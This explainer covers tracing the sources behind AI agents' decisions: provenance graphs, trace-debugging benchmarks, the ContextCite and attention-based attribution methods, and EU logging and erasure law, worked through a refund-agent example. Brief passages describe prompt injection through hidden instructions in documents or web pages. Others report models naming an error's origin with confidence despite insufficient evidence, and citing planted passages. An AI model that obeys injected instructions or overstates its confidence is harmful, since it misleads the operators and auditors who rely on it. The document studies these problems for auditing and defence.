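Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and it shows only that the queries are possible. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the real one because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development. They did not measure how often a search found the true cause of an error or whether it saved time.

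The PROV-AGENT paper also gives no figure for overhead. *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019) measured it in a supercomputer simulation without AI agents. Recording provenance took 0.3% of about 17 days of computing time, and extracting the scientific data took another 1.49%. The overhead was low partly because each task lasted several seconds and the most demanding recording happened on a separate machine. Model calls often take seconds too, so the slowdown for agents is probably also small, although full prompts need more storage.

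### Tracing one error backward and forward

In an invented run of this workflow, the printer makes a part with 100 layers, and an inspector finds that layer 42 overheated. The agent's decision for that layer was to raise the heat by 15%. The investigator works backward from it:

1. Tool run 42 generated the decision. It used the simulation results for layer 42, their scores, and the decision for layer 41, which was a small and normal change.
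2. The graph links the tool run to a model call. The prompt has the correct scores, and the response picks the option with the highest one, so the model made a reasonable choice.
3. An evaluation task generated the scores from the simulation results. The investigator repeats the calculation and gets the same scores.
4. The physics model generated the results from a sensor reading. That reading is 200 degrees lower than the ones for the layers before it.
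5. The sensor driver generated the reading, using the experiment setup. The setup is correct and is the same for every layer.

The error began with the sensor reading. The physics model predicted that a cold layer would need more heat, and every later step processed the bad data correctly. The links narrowed the search to a few items at each step, but the investigator still had to judge whether each item was wrong.

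Next, the investigator follows the links forward from the reading to find what else it affected. The links lead to the simulation results, the scores and the decision for layer 42. Tool run 43 used that decision, tool run 44 used the next one, and so on to the end of the print. The search returns the 59 decisions for layers 42 to 100, which means the reading did not affect the first 41.

This list is probably too long. A *used* link records only that a source was present, and the agent might have made the same choice for layer 90 without it. Removing a source and rerunning the model can help narrow the list.

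The graph can also miss physical effects. An overheated layer warms the next one, which changes the next sensor reading. In the history that Souza and colleagues describe, a reading links back only to the driver and the experiment setup, not to the previous layer's decision. The search above still finds the later layers because each decision feeds into the next. If the agent didn't use its earlier decisions, the search would stop at layer 42 and miss the effect of the hot metal. The laboratory could fix this by adding each printed layer to the graph, since a PROV entity can be a physical object.

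### What a chronological log leaves out

Suppose the laboratory had only a chronological list of events, and the sensor driver had sent a corrected reading two seconds after the false one.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Sensor reading arrives, layer 42 |
| 14:03:08 | Physics model starts |
| 14:03:09 | Sensor reading arrives, layer 42 |
| 14:03:15 | Physics model finishes |
| 14:03:16 | Evaluation finishes |
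| 14:03:21 | Decision: raise heat by 15% |

The physics model may have loaded the first reading, or it may have taken a few seconds to start and loaded the second. An investigator who opens the latest reading for layer 42 will find a normal temperature, and may blame the physics model or the agent. The log also doesn't show whether decision 42 was among the agent's inputs for layer 43, so the laboratory would have to guess which later results to distrust.

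Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *AgentTrails* about the chronological logs agents usually produce, and built a prototype that converts them into provenance graphs. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations because a step can follow another without depending on it. OpenTelemetry's nested spans show which step started another, but not necessarily which step used another's output.

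The laboratory could avoid this problem without a special graph database. If each log entry listed the identifiers of its inputs and outputs, a program could build the same graph from the log later.

### How well models find errors in traces

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find errors in agent traces. It used 148 traces, in a format based on OpenTelemetry, from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark or fixing software bugs in SWE-bench. Human annotators marked 841 errors in these traces. Each model had to read a whole trace and list its errors. The best model scored 11% overall on joint accuracy, the strictest score, which requires both the right step and the right type of error. Models did worse on longer traces.

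By May 2026 the best reported scores were much higher. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had a model assess each step separately, sometimes with context from neighbouring steps, and also checked the run as a whole.

| Method | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
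| GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 assesses each step (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer model did no better than the older one when it had to read a whole trace at once, and 23% of the SWE-bench traces were too long for it. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from splitting up the trace.

The 60% figures call for caution, partly because the researchers work for Deepchecks, the company behind the method. They define joint accuracy as the share of *reported* errors that match an annotation, so missed errors don't lower the score. They also found inconsistent labels in TRAIL. In one trace, the agent kept calling a tool with malformed arguments, and the annotators blamed the tool in two steps and the model in the next two.

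*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on 143 of the TRAIL traces. GPT-4o, given each step's name, status and attributes, never picked the exact step the annotators had marked. Always guessing the middle of the trace was right 10% of the time on GAIA and 3% on SWE-bench. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might well beat this guess.

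### Whether better records help

These scores don't show what the records themselves contribute. Testing that requires changing what the log contains while keeping the failed runs the same, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With complete logs, a model found the decisive step in 30% of the runs. Removing the inputs to each step and keeping the outputs lowered this to 19%. This is good evidence for recording what was in the prompt. But the logs held the full text of the inputs, so the result doesn't show whether a list of identifiers would be enough.

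Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much links between steps help in tracing a failure. On 125 failed runs, Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46.4% from the raw log and 52.0% from a graph of how earlier outputs affected later ones. A more elaborate system, in which the model built its own graph and explored it step by step, reached 55.2%, or 11 more runs than with the raw log. A model inferred all these links after the run. Links that the program records during the run might help more, or they might add little to what a strong model can infer for itself.

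*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is the study closest to testing provenance on its own. In its synthetic runs, an agent has to update a certain record, but one step picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, the program looks up the reference and updates that record, and a final check fails. Five models then had to find the step that picked the wrong reference.

With the complete trace, the models found the failure's origin in 40% to 100% of cases. Zhu and Pu then removed the table that connects references to records, along with any retrieved provenance documents, and accuracy fell to between 9% and 66%. Without the content of the decisions, accuracy was zero. Removing the links between steps had mixed effects, and some models did better without them. With only the fields that fit general OpenTelemetry conventions, the models detected nearly every failure but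 found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

Zhu and Pu also made pairs of traces that looked identical but had different origins, so the correct answer was that the origin couldn't be determined. On the more detailed of these traces, two of the five models named an origin every time, despite instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient. A laboratory that gives a model an incomplete log may therefore still get a confident answer.

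There is less evidence from studies of people. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace, so faster diagnosis could save a lot of time. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, report that users understood runs and diagnosed errors more accurately and efficiently with an interactive display of a coding agent's trace than with the agent's ordinary logs. *AgentStepper* (2026), a study of a debugger for coding agents, found that people understood a run about equally well with and without the debugger, with median scores of 67% and 64%. Its bug-finding test had only five people in the debugger group. Both studies mainly tested ways of presenting a run, rather than whether the log identifies the sources.

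No study seems to have measured the benefit of source identifiers separately from that of logging in general. Even Zhu and Pu left the step identifiers visible throughout and removed documents as well as references. A direct test would give investigators the same failed runs with the same text, and add source identifiers and versions for only half of them.

Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain from source to outcome, across evidence, tools, memory, safety and recovery from errors. Their catalogue is a selection, so they may have missed one, and no independent second person checked their ratings. It omits the benchmarks of Chen and colleagues and of Zhu and Pu, but those test whether a model can find the faulty step, which is only part of the chain.

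A complete benchmark would be hard to build. To measure how much of a run a trace covers, for example, researchers need to know what the trace left out, which an ordinary run doesn't record. Wang and colleagues suggest running agents in a harness that logs everything and comparing ordinary traces with that log. Memory benchmarks are also incomplete, since neither of the two in their catalogue tests whether an investigator can trace a memory item back to its source.

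## ContextCite: testing whether a source changed the answer

The shop's engineers ran a *removal test* when they deleted m-318 and reran the fourth call. A more precise version measures how much less likely the original answer becomes without the source.

The engineers can do this without generating new answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The engineers can therefore give the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. In an invented example, the tool call that approves the refund has a probability of 0.90 with all six sources, 0.90 without the web page and 0.20 without m-318.

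Testing the tool call is better than testing the whole reply to the customer, because removing a source can make the reply's exact wording much less likely even if the decision stays the same.

Testing sources one at a time takes one model call per source. Six sources take only six calls, but the engineers may want to know which sentence affected the answer, and a long document can have hundreds of sentences.

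### Random removals and a linear formula

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made removal tests practical for long texts. Their method usually treats each sentence as a source:

1. Make 32 shortened versions of the text. In each version, keep or drop every sentence at random, with a 50% chance of each.
2. For each version, compute the probability of the original answer.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that are still there.
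4. Use each sentence's weight in the formula as its score.

If *v*ᵢ is 1 when source *i* is in the version and 0 when it isn't, and *p* is the probability of the original answer, the formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

The left side is the *log-odds* of the answer. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the effects of several sources can be added together, which doesn't work with probabilities because they can't go above 1. In the refund example, removing m-318 lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to −1.39, a drop of about 3.6.

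One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and only 32 results, so many sets of weights would fit perfectly. ContextCite uses LASSO, which minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*_d|. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, if *k* of the *d* sentences matter, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, so going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles that number.

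Scoring an answer this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it, although the 32 calls can run in parallel. The same calls can also be used to score any other statement in the answer.

### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores could rank the effects of new random removals. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried, including one-at-a-time removal. Both tests measure how well the scores predict the effects of removal, so they can't detect cases where those effects misrepresent a sentence's influence on the answer.

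Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document, provides a more independent test because the researchers know which sentence caused the answer. According to the paper's main text, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the top score more than 95% of the time. In the detailed results, the rate was lower for two of the three sets of attacks, at 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for a machine-optimised set. For the other machine-optimised set, it was 90 out of 91.

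One of the misses shows how ContextCite can help with debugging. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack text.

ContextCite can also miss indirect effects. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no sources for the second sentence, because it follows from the first. The same problem arises across an agent's calls. If m-318 led the model to write "this is a loyal customer" in an earlier response, that sentence stays in the fourth prompt after the engineers remove m-318. To account for this effect, they should rerun the agent from the point where m-318 first entered a prompt.

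### When two sources say the same thing

In another invented example, the agent tells the customer that the headphones arrived on 9 April. The prompt contains the order lookup and an email from the courier, which both give that date, and the refund policy, which doesn't. The model needs only the order lookup or the email to get the date right.

| Sources removed | Probability of "9 April" |
|---|---|
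| None | 0.95 |
| Order lookup | 0.95 |
| Courier's email | 0.95 |
| Refund policy | 0.95 |
| Order lookup and courier's email | 0.05 |

Removing the sources one at a time gives all three a score of zero. An engineer might conclude that the model made up the date and happened to be right.

ContextCite does better here because some of its random versions drop both sources. If it tried all eight combinations equally often, without the penalty, the weights would be 2.94 for the order lookup, 2.94 for the email and 0 for the policy. If only the order lookup gave the date, its weight would be 5.89, so the two copies share the credit equally. But the formula now wrongly predicts that removing the order lookup alone would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.81, when in fact the probability stays the same.

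More copies make this worse. With *k* copies, each gets 1/2^(*k*−1) of the weight that a single copy would get. Five copies get a sixteenth each, less than a third in total. All five are missing from only about one in 32 random versions, so 32 calls may include no version without the fact, and its effect would go undetected. An agent that has stored the same fact in several memory items could easily have this problem.

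The *Shapley value*, from game theory, shares credit more fairly by averaging what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be put in. Here the order lookup and the email would each get 0.45, half of the full 0.90. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar example, in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. One-at-a-time removal gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points. The drawback is that an exact calculation needs a call for every combination of sources, which means 64 calls for six sources and over a million for 20.

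*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeatedly removing sources, and it matches human annotations as well as a standard approximation does, at less than 7% of the cost. But it computes its scores from the question, the sources and the finished answer, without testing how the model responds to changes, so the scores are probably closer to measuring a source's support for the answer than its influence on it.

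Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for about 20% of questions about long PDFs, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark's makers had marked. Human reviewers found copies that the first search had missed, so the true share may be closer to a third. The researchers then covered the marked location in documents with known copies and asked four models the questions again. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after this but not after every copy was covered. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, but all four, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, showed the effect clearly.

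The remedy is to find the copies first and remove them together. Content hashes can find exact copies, but not a sentence that repeats a number from a chart. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering them all. Even then, a removal test can show only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model read.

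### Cheaper estimates from attention

When a model writes a token, components called *attention heads* control how much information it draws from each earlier token. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one. The model computes these weights anyway, so using them to estimate influence takes much less computation.

The simplest method, which *AttnTrace* (2025) describes as a baseline, scores each source by the average attention weight between its tokens and the answer's tokens. In the ContextCite experiments, a similar measure did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Averaging counts every attention head equally, although some heads copy facts from the text and others seem to do unrelated work.

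Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives source *i* the score

*w*ᵢ = Σ *θ*ₕ *a*ₕ(*i*)

where *a*ₕ(*i*) is the attention that head *h* pays to source *i*, averaged over the answer's tokens, and *θ*ₕ is the head's learned coefficient. AT2 learns the coefficients from random removals on 2,000 training examples, with 32 removals each. That takes about 64,000 model calls, but only once for each model. Afterwards, scoring an answer takes less than half as long as one pass of the model over the text. AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every answer.

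After about 2,000 answers, training and using AT2 takes less computation than ContextCite, which needs 32 calls per answer. The shop's agent makes 40,000 model calls a day, so it would reach that point in a little over an hour if the shop scored every answer. But the shop would have to retrain AT2 whenever it changed models, and AT2 needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide.

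*OmniTrace* (2026) adds up the attention in the last third of the model's layers, which needs no training and works for images and audio as well as text. A second version learns weights for the attention heads from the effects of hiding sources, much like AT2. Methods trained this way are trained to predict the result of a removal test, so they probably work poorly on repeated facts too.

### What the model already knew

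A model can also know a fact from its training. Many shops have a 30-day refund period, so a model might apply one without any policy in the prompt. Removing the refund policy would then not change the answer. The training acts as another copy of the source that the engineers can't remove.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this directly. They used ContextCite and three other methods to score passages for a model and for a copy that they had trained further on certain texts. They argue that if a passage helps answer a question, its score shouldn't depend on whether the model has seen it before. But the passages' rankings changed a good deal after the extra training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical. The scores also didn't distinguish between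 passages the model had learned and passages new to it.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the model would have applied a 30-day limit without the policy, the policy had no influence in the sense used here, and a score near zero is correct. But that score doesn't show that the policy is irrelevant, so it doesn't justify removing the policy from the prompt or telling an auditor that the decision had no basis in it. The engineer can also run the model with no sources. If the answer is still likely, the model could have produced it from training alone, although that doesn't prove that it did.

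Conversely, models often ignore text in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). So the shop's complete, up-to-date policy could be in the prompt and still have no effect on the answer.

Some researchers look inside the model for the difference between answers driven by the prompt and answers driven by training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the model's internal values and reports that it can tell the two apart, even on types of data it wasn't trained on. The method in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) finds average differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. It can't tell which source the model used for any single answer, which is what an auditor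 with one disputed refund needs to know.

*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a simpler test, counting a statement as coming from the prompt if the prompt implies it. By this measure, models use less from the later parts of the prompt, and reasoning models use the prompt less overall. But the test only shows that the prompt supports a statement, since a model can state something from memory that the prompt also implies.

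### Whether a model's citations match its sources

Asking the model for citations takes much less computation than any of these tests. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains why a correct citation can still mislead. A model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. That citation looks the same as one from a model that got the answer from the document.

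In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) measured how easily citations move to the wrong source. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and asked it to cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

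The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse.

The experiment measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, so these figures don't show that one in seven ordinary citations is wrong. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may just be following its instructions, since the altered passage contains the claim's words. Larger and newer models may do better. The result is still a warning for auditors, who will find the right words in the passage when they check such a citation and may not look any further.

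A model can also report on its sources after it has answered. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models simple factual questions with a one-sentence document in the prompt. They then edited each model's cache, which holds the intermediate results for the text so far, and asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

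Replacing the document at that stage never changed the report. Copying in the cached results for the question and answer from a run with a different document always changed the report to match that run. The models were therefore using something left over from producing the answer rather than checking the document again.

The models' reports are more than guesses, but they can still be inaccurate. Given the document "The capital of France is Paris," they answered "Paris" and said that the answer came from the document. They also answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document, so by a removal test the first document had no influence on the answer. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the cached results reflect which source the model used or only that a suitable source was available.

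### What it takes to rerun an agent

A removal test needs the full text of the prompt, which identifiers alone can't provide, and the same version of the model that produced the answer. If the provider has retired that version, the test can only show how its replacement would have behaved.

The engineers should first decide what they want to explain. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action can have several explanations. An auditor might ask which policy led the agent to choose a tool, or where the agent got the reservation number it passed to that tool. The answers are in different parts of the history. In the refund case, m-318 may explain why the agent approved a refund, while the order lookup explains why it refunded that order. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls,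 observations and memories, so an engineer can score each one as a possible cause.

An agent's later steps also depend on the world outside the prompt. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests whether a memory item caused an action by running the agent with the original item and with a neutralised version. Both runs start from the same saved state, including the tools and the environment, and use the same random seed. For the shop, the saved environment should include a copy of the payment system, or the test will send out real refunds. *DriftGuard* repeats each pair three times and takes the majority result. Neutralising the item also avoids a problem with deleting it, which can change the meaning of the surrounding text. For example, deleting "Charlie lives in New York" from between a sentence about John and "He sometimes visits San Francisco" makes "he" refer to John.

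The engineers also need to repeat the runs. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions when they gave it identical input. Engineers who can read the exact probability of an answer don't need to sample, but many hosted models don't provide it. The engineers can instead run the agent many times and count how often it gives each answer.

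Three pairs of runs can be too few. Suppose the agent approves the refund in all three runs with m-318 and in none of the three without it. If m-318 had no effect and three of the six runs were going to end in a refund anyway, there would still be a 10% chance that all three refunds fell in the same group. If ten pairs split as cleanly, there would be almost no doubt that m-318 had an effect.

Training a model to predict the results of reruns can reduce the number needed. *TRACER* (2026) trains a model to predict how shortening one tool's output will affect the rest of the run. When the researchers checked the predictions against actual reruns, 84% had the direction of the effect right. That may be accurate enough for managing an agent's prompt, but it is weak evidence that a particular source caused a wrong refund.

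### Choosing between presence and influence

Logging every source in the prompt is easy, but the list is too long. *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system, gives the model a set of documents and then checks which of them directly support the answer. This cut the average number of documents it reported, and so the number a reader would have to check, from 5.00 to 2.31 without affecting the quality of the answers.

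Estimating influence can give a shorter list of sources, but running ContextCite on all of the shop's 40,000 daily calls would add 1.28 million model calls a day. *LMLineage* (2026) argues that a tool for tracing agents in production should run outside the agent, without extra model calls or a graphics processor. Removal tests don't meet that standard, and they can also miss a source, as in the example with two delivery dates.

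| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which refunds might a typo in revision 7 have affected? | Source records |
| Did the agent have the rule in section 6? | The source record, including the portion |
| What should the shop change to prevent the mistake? | A removal test |
| Did an instruction hidden in the web page cause the refund? | A removal test, if no other source contains it |
| Was the refund justified? | Neither; someone has to compare the policy with the delivery date |
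| Which of two copies did the model read? | Neither |

For most operators, it makes sense to log which sources were in the prompt for every call, and to test whether a source changed the answer only in disputed cases. Twenty disputed refunds a day would take 640 extra calls. The shop can run a removal test months later if it has kept the text and the model is still available, but it can't reconstruct a missing source record from influence scores.

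If a source turns out to be false or hostile, the shop should use the longer list. A removal test could miss a refund based on a false claim if a second source repeated the claim, because removing the first source might not change the answer.

The log should also record influence scores as estimates, with the method, the model version and the number of runs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues suggest recording a "candidate" link when content could have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports it. A reviewer can later confirm or reject the link.

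## European law: keeping logs for auditors and erasing personal data

In the European Union, two laws can restrict the shop's choice of what to log and how long to keep it. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for some AI systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may hold and gives people a right to have it erased. An agent's log often contains personal data, so both laws can apply to the same log.

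### What the AI Act requires in a log

The Act's logging rules cover only *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding on public benefits. Handling headphone refunds is not on the list, so the shop's agent almost certainly falls outside these rules. That could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments.

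Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page with the official text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, or to the deployer's monitoring during use. (The *provider* is the company that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.)

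The article requires a record of events and does not mention the sources of a prompt. An entry such as "Model call at 10:02:22, refund approved" records an event, but it may not be enough, because the article also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". An authority could reasonably argue that nobody can trace an agent's loan decision without knowing what the agent had read. The rules don't apply yet, so no authority has had to decide the question.

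European law sets a minimum list of what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system checked, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Logging the database and the matching input is close to recording sources. But the list doesn't include the database's version, even though a police watchlist can change every day.

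Some specialists think the article covers more than its wording suggests. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links the article to finding the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and to giving training and reference datasets unique identifiers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or to oversight that nobody exercised. For the shop, that would mean also logging whether a manager looked at the refund before the money went out.

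### How long to keep logs, and from when

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets this rule for providers, in the text reproduced on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same rule for deployers.

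If the provider's server supplied part of a high-risk agent's prompt, as OpenAI's server does for Codex, an auditor might therefore need logs from both companies to examine one decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were running late. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

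| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

The amendment keeps the wording of the three logging articles but narrows their scope. It moves machinery to a group of products that the articles don't directly cover. For the remaining products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU product law already gives equal protection.

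Six months is a short time to keep logs for an audit. The same amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, up to five years after an infringement to fine the companies it supervises. If an investigation starts in the second year, the company may have already lawfully deleted the logs. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but the order can't recover deleted logs.

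### Data minimisation and the right to erasure

The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 5's principle of *data minimisation* allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A log for finding slow model calls doesn't need the customer's message, and one for auditing refunds may need the delivery date but not the delivery address. The harness in the headphones example applied this principle by putting only 6 of the order's 31 fields into the prompt. Article 5 also limits how long a company may keep data in a form that identifies someone.

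Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent that the company relied on. But a company can keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, or to bring or defend a legal claim. The company normally has one month to respond to a request.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way to data protection law, but the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to a legal duty to keep data. The most natural reading is that a company may refuse to erase only the data it needs to keep to meet the logging duty. The Act requires logs of events, so a company that logs whole prompts will find it hard to argue that the Act forbids it to erase them. Storing the prompt text separately makes it much easier to tell which data the company may keep, though a court could still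 decide differently.

### One request, worked through

On 10 June 2026, three weeks after the refund, the customer asks the shop to erase her data, and the shop accepts that she has the right. Suppose a six-month logging duty requires the shop to keep the log of her refund until 20 November. The log holds source records, and the shop keeps the texts in a separate store for 60 days, so all the texts are still there.

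The shop first has to find her data. From her account, it can find message 20417, the order and m-318, then look up their identifiers in the source records to find every model call that received any of them. Without the records, somebody would have to search the stored texts for her name, and would miss m-318, which doesn't contain it.

| Source | What the shop deletes | What an auditor can still establish |
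|---|---|---|
| System prompt, version 14 | Nothing | The exact text |
| Memory item m-318 | The text, in both the memory store and the text store | A memory item was in the prompt, in second place |
| Customer's message | The text | A message was in the prompt, and when |
| Order lookup | The saved result | The agent received 6 of 31 fields about an order |
| Refund policy, revision 7 | Nothing | The exact text of section 3 |
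| Web page | Nothing | The exact text, until the 60 days are over |

The shop also deletes the January chat, the agent's replies to her, any copies of m-318 in old traces, and any memories the agent derived from these texts, if it can find them. Accounting law will usually require the shop to keep the amount and date of the refund for some years, but probably not the date the headphones arrived.

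An auditor who comes in August can show what kinds of source the agent had, that the 30-day rule was in its prompt, and that it approved a refund. But the delivery date is gone, so the auditor can't prove that the customer was eleven days late and that the refund was therefore a mistake. Nobody can run a removal test on m-318 either, because its text is missing.

The shop can avoid much of this loss if the harness logs the deciding fact at the time of the refund, such as "41 days since delivery, limit 30". This record is still personal data while the shop can connect it to the customer, but it contains far less than the order lookup and has exactly the information needed to audit refunds. If the customer is disputing the refund, the shop can also keep the texts it needs for its defence. The possibility of a future lawsuit is a much weaker reason to keep them.

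To cover backups as well, the shop can encrypt each customer's texts with a separate key and destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Destroying the key doesn't justify keeping the backups forever, though. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* reported that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, warned in draft guidelines on blockchains that even perfect encryption will eventually become insecure.

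After 20 November the logging duty no longer exempts the entries about this customer from erasure. If the shop wants to keep its log for two years, it needs another reason to keep her entries.

### When an identifier is personal data

Deleting the text doesn't necessarily remove all personal data from the log, because a code such as "Message 20417" may itself be personal data. A ruling by the EU's highest court on a very similar kind of code suggests this.

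The case, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code for audit purposes, so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment. The SRB then sent 1,104 of the comments, with their codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect a code to a person.

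The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The coded comments were still personal data for the SRB, because it could look up who had written them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. The Court rejected the argument that *pseudonymised* data, which identifies someone only when combined with separately kept information, is always personal data for everyone. If a recipient passes such data on to someone who may well be able to identify the people, the data counts as personal for that transfer and afterwards.

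The dispute arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court noted that the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way and that the two definitions must be interpreted alike. So m-318 and message 20417 are personal data for the shop as long as any of its tables connects them to the customer's account. Deleting that table may not be enough, because the shop could still match the exact times in the log to a refund in its accounts from the same morning. An outside auditor who receives only the log may be in Deloitte's position, but probably not if they also have the list of payments.

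The Court also decided that the SRB's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify whose data it was collecting. The shop should therefore mention its auditors in its privacy notice, even if the log would be anonymous to them.

A keyed hash stops most employees from testing guesses about the hashed text, but the shop has the key. After deleting the order lookup, the shop could still recover the delivery date from the remaining hash by guessing, if it knew the other fields. It would be safer for the shop to use a separate hash key for each customer, both for her texts and for the hash of the complete prompt, and to destroy that key when she asks for erasure. As with a deleted salt, nobody can then use the remaining hashes to test guesses or to check a later copy.

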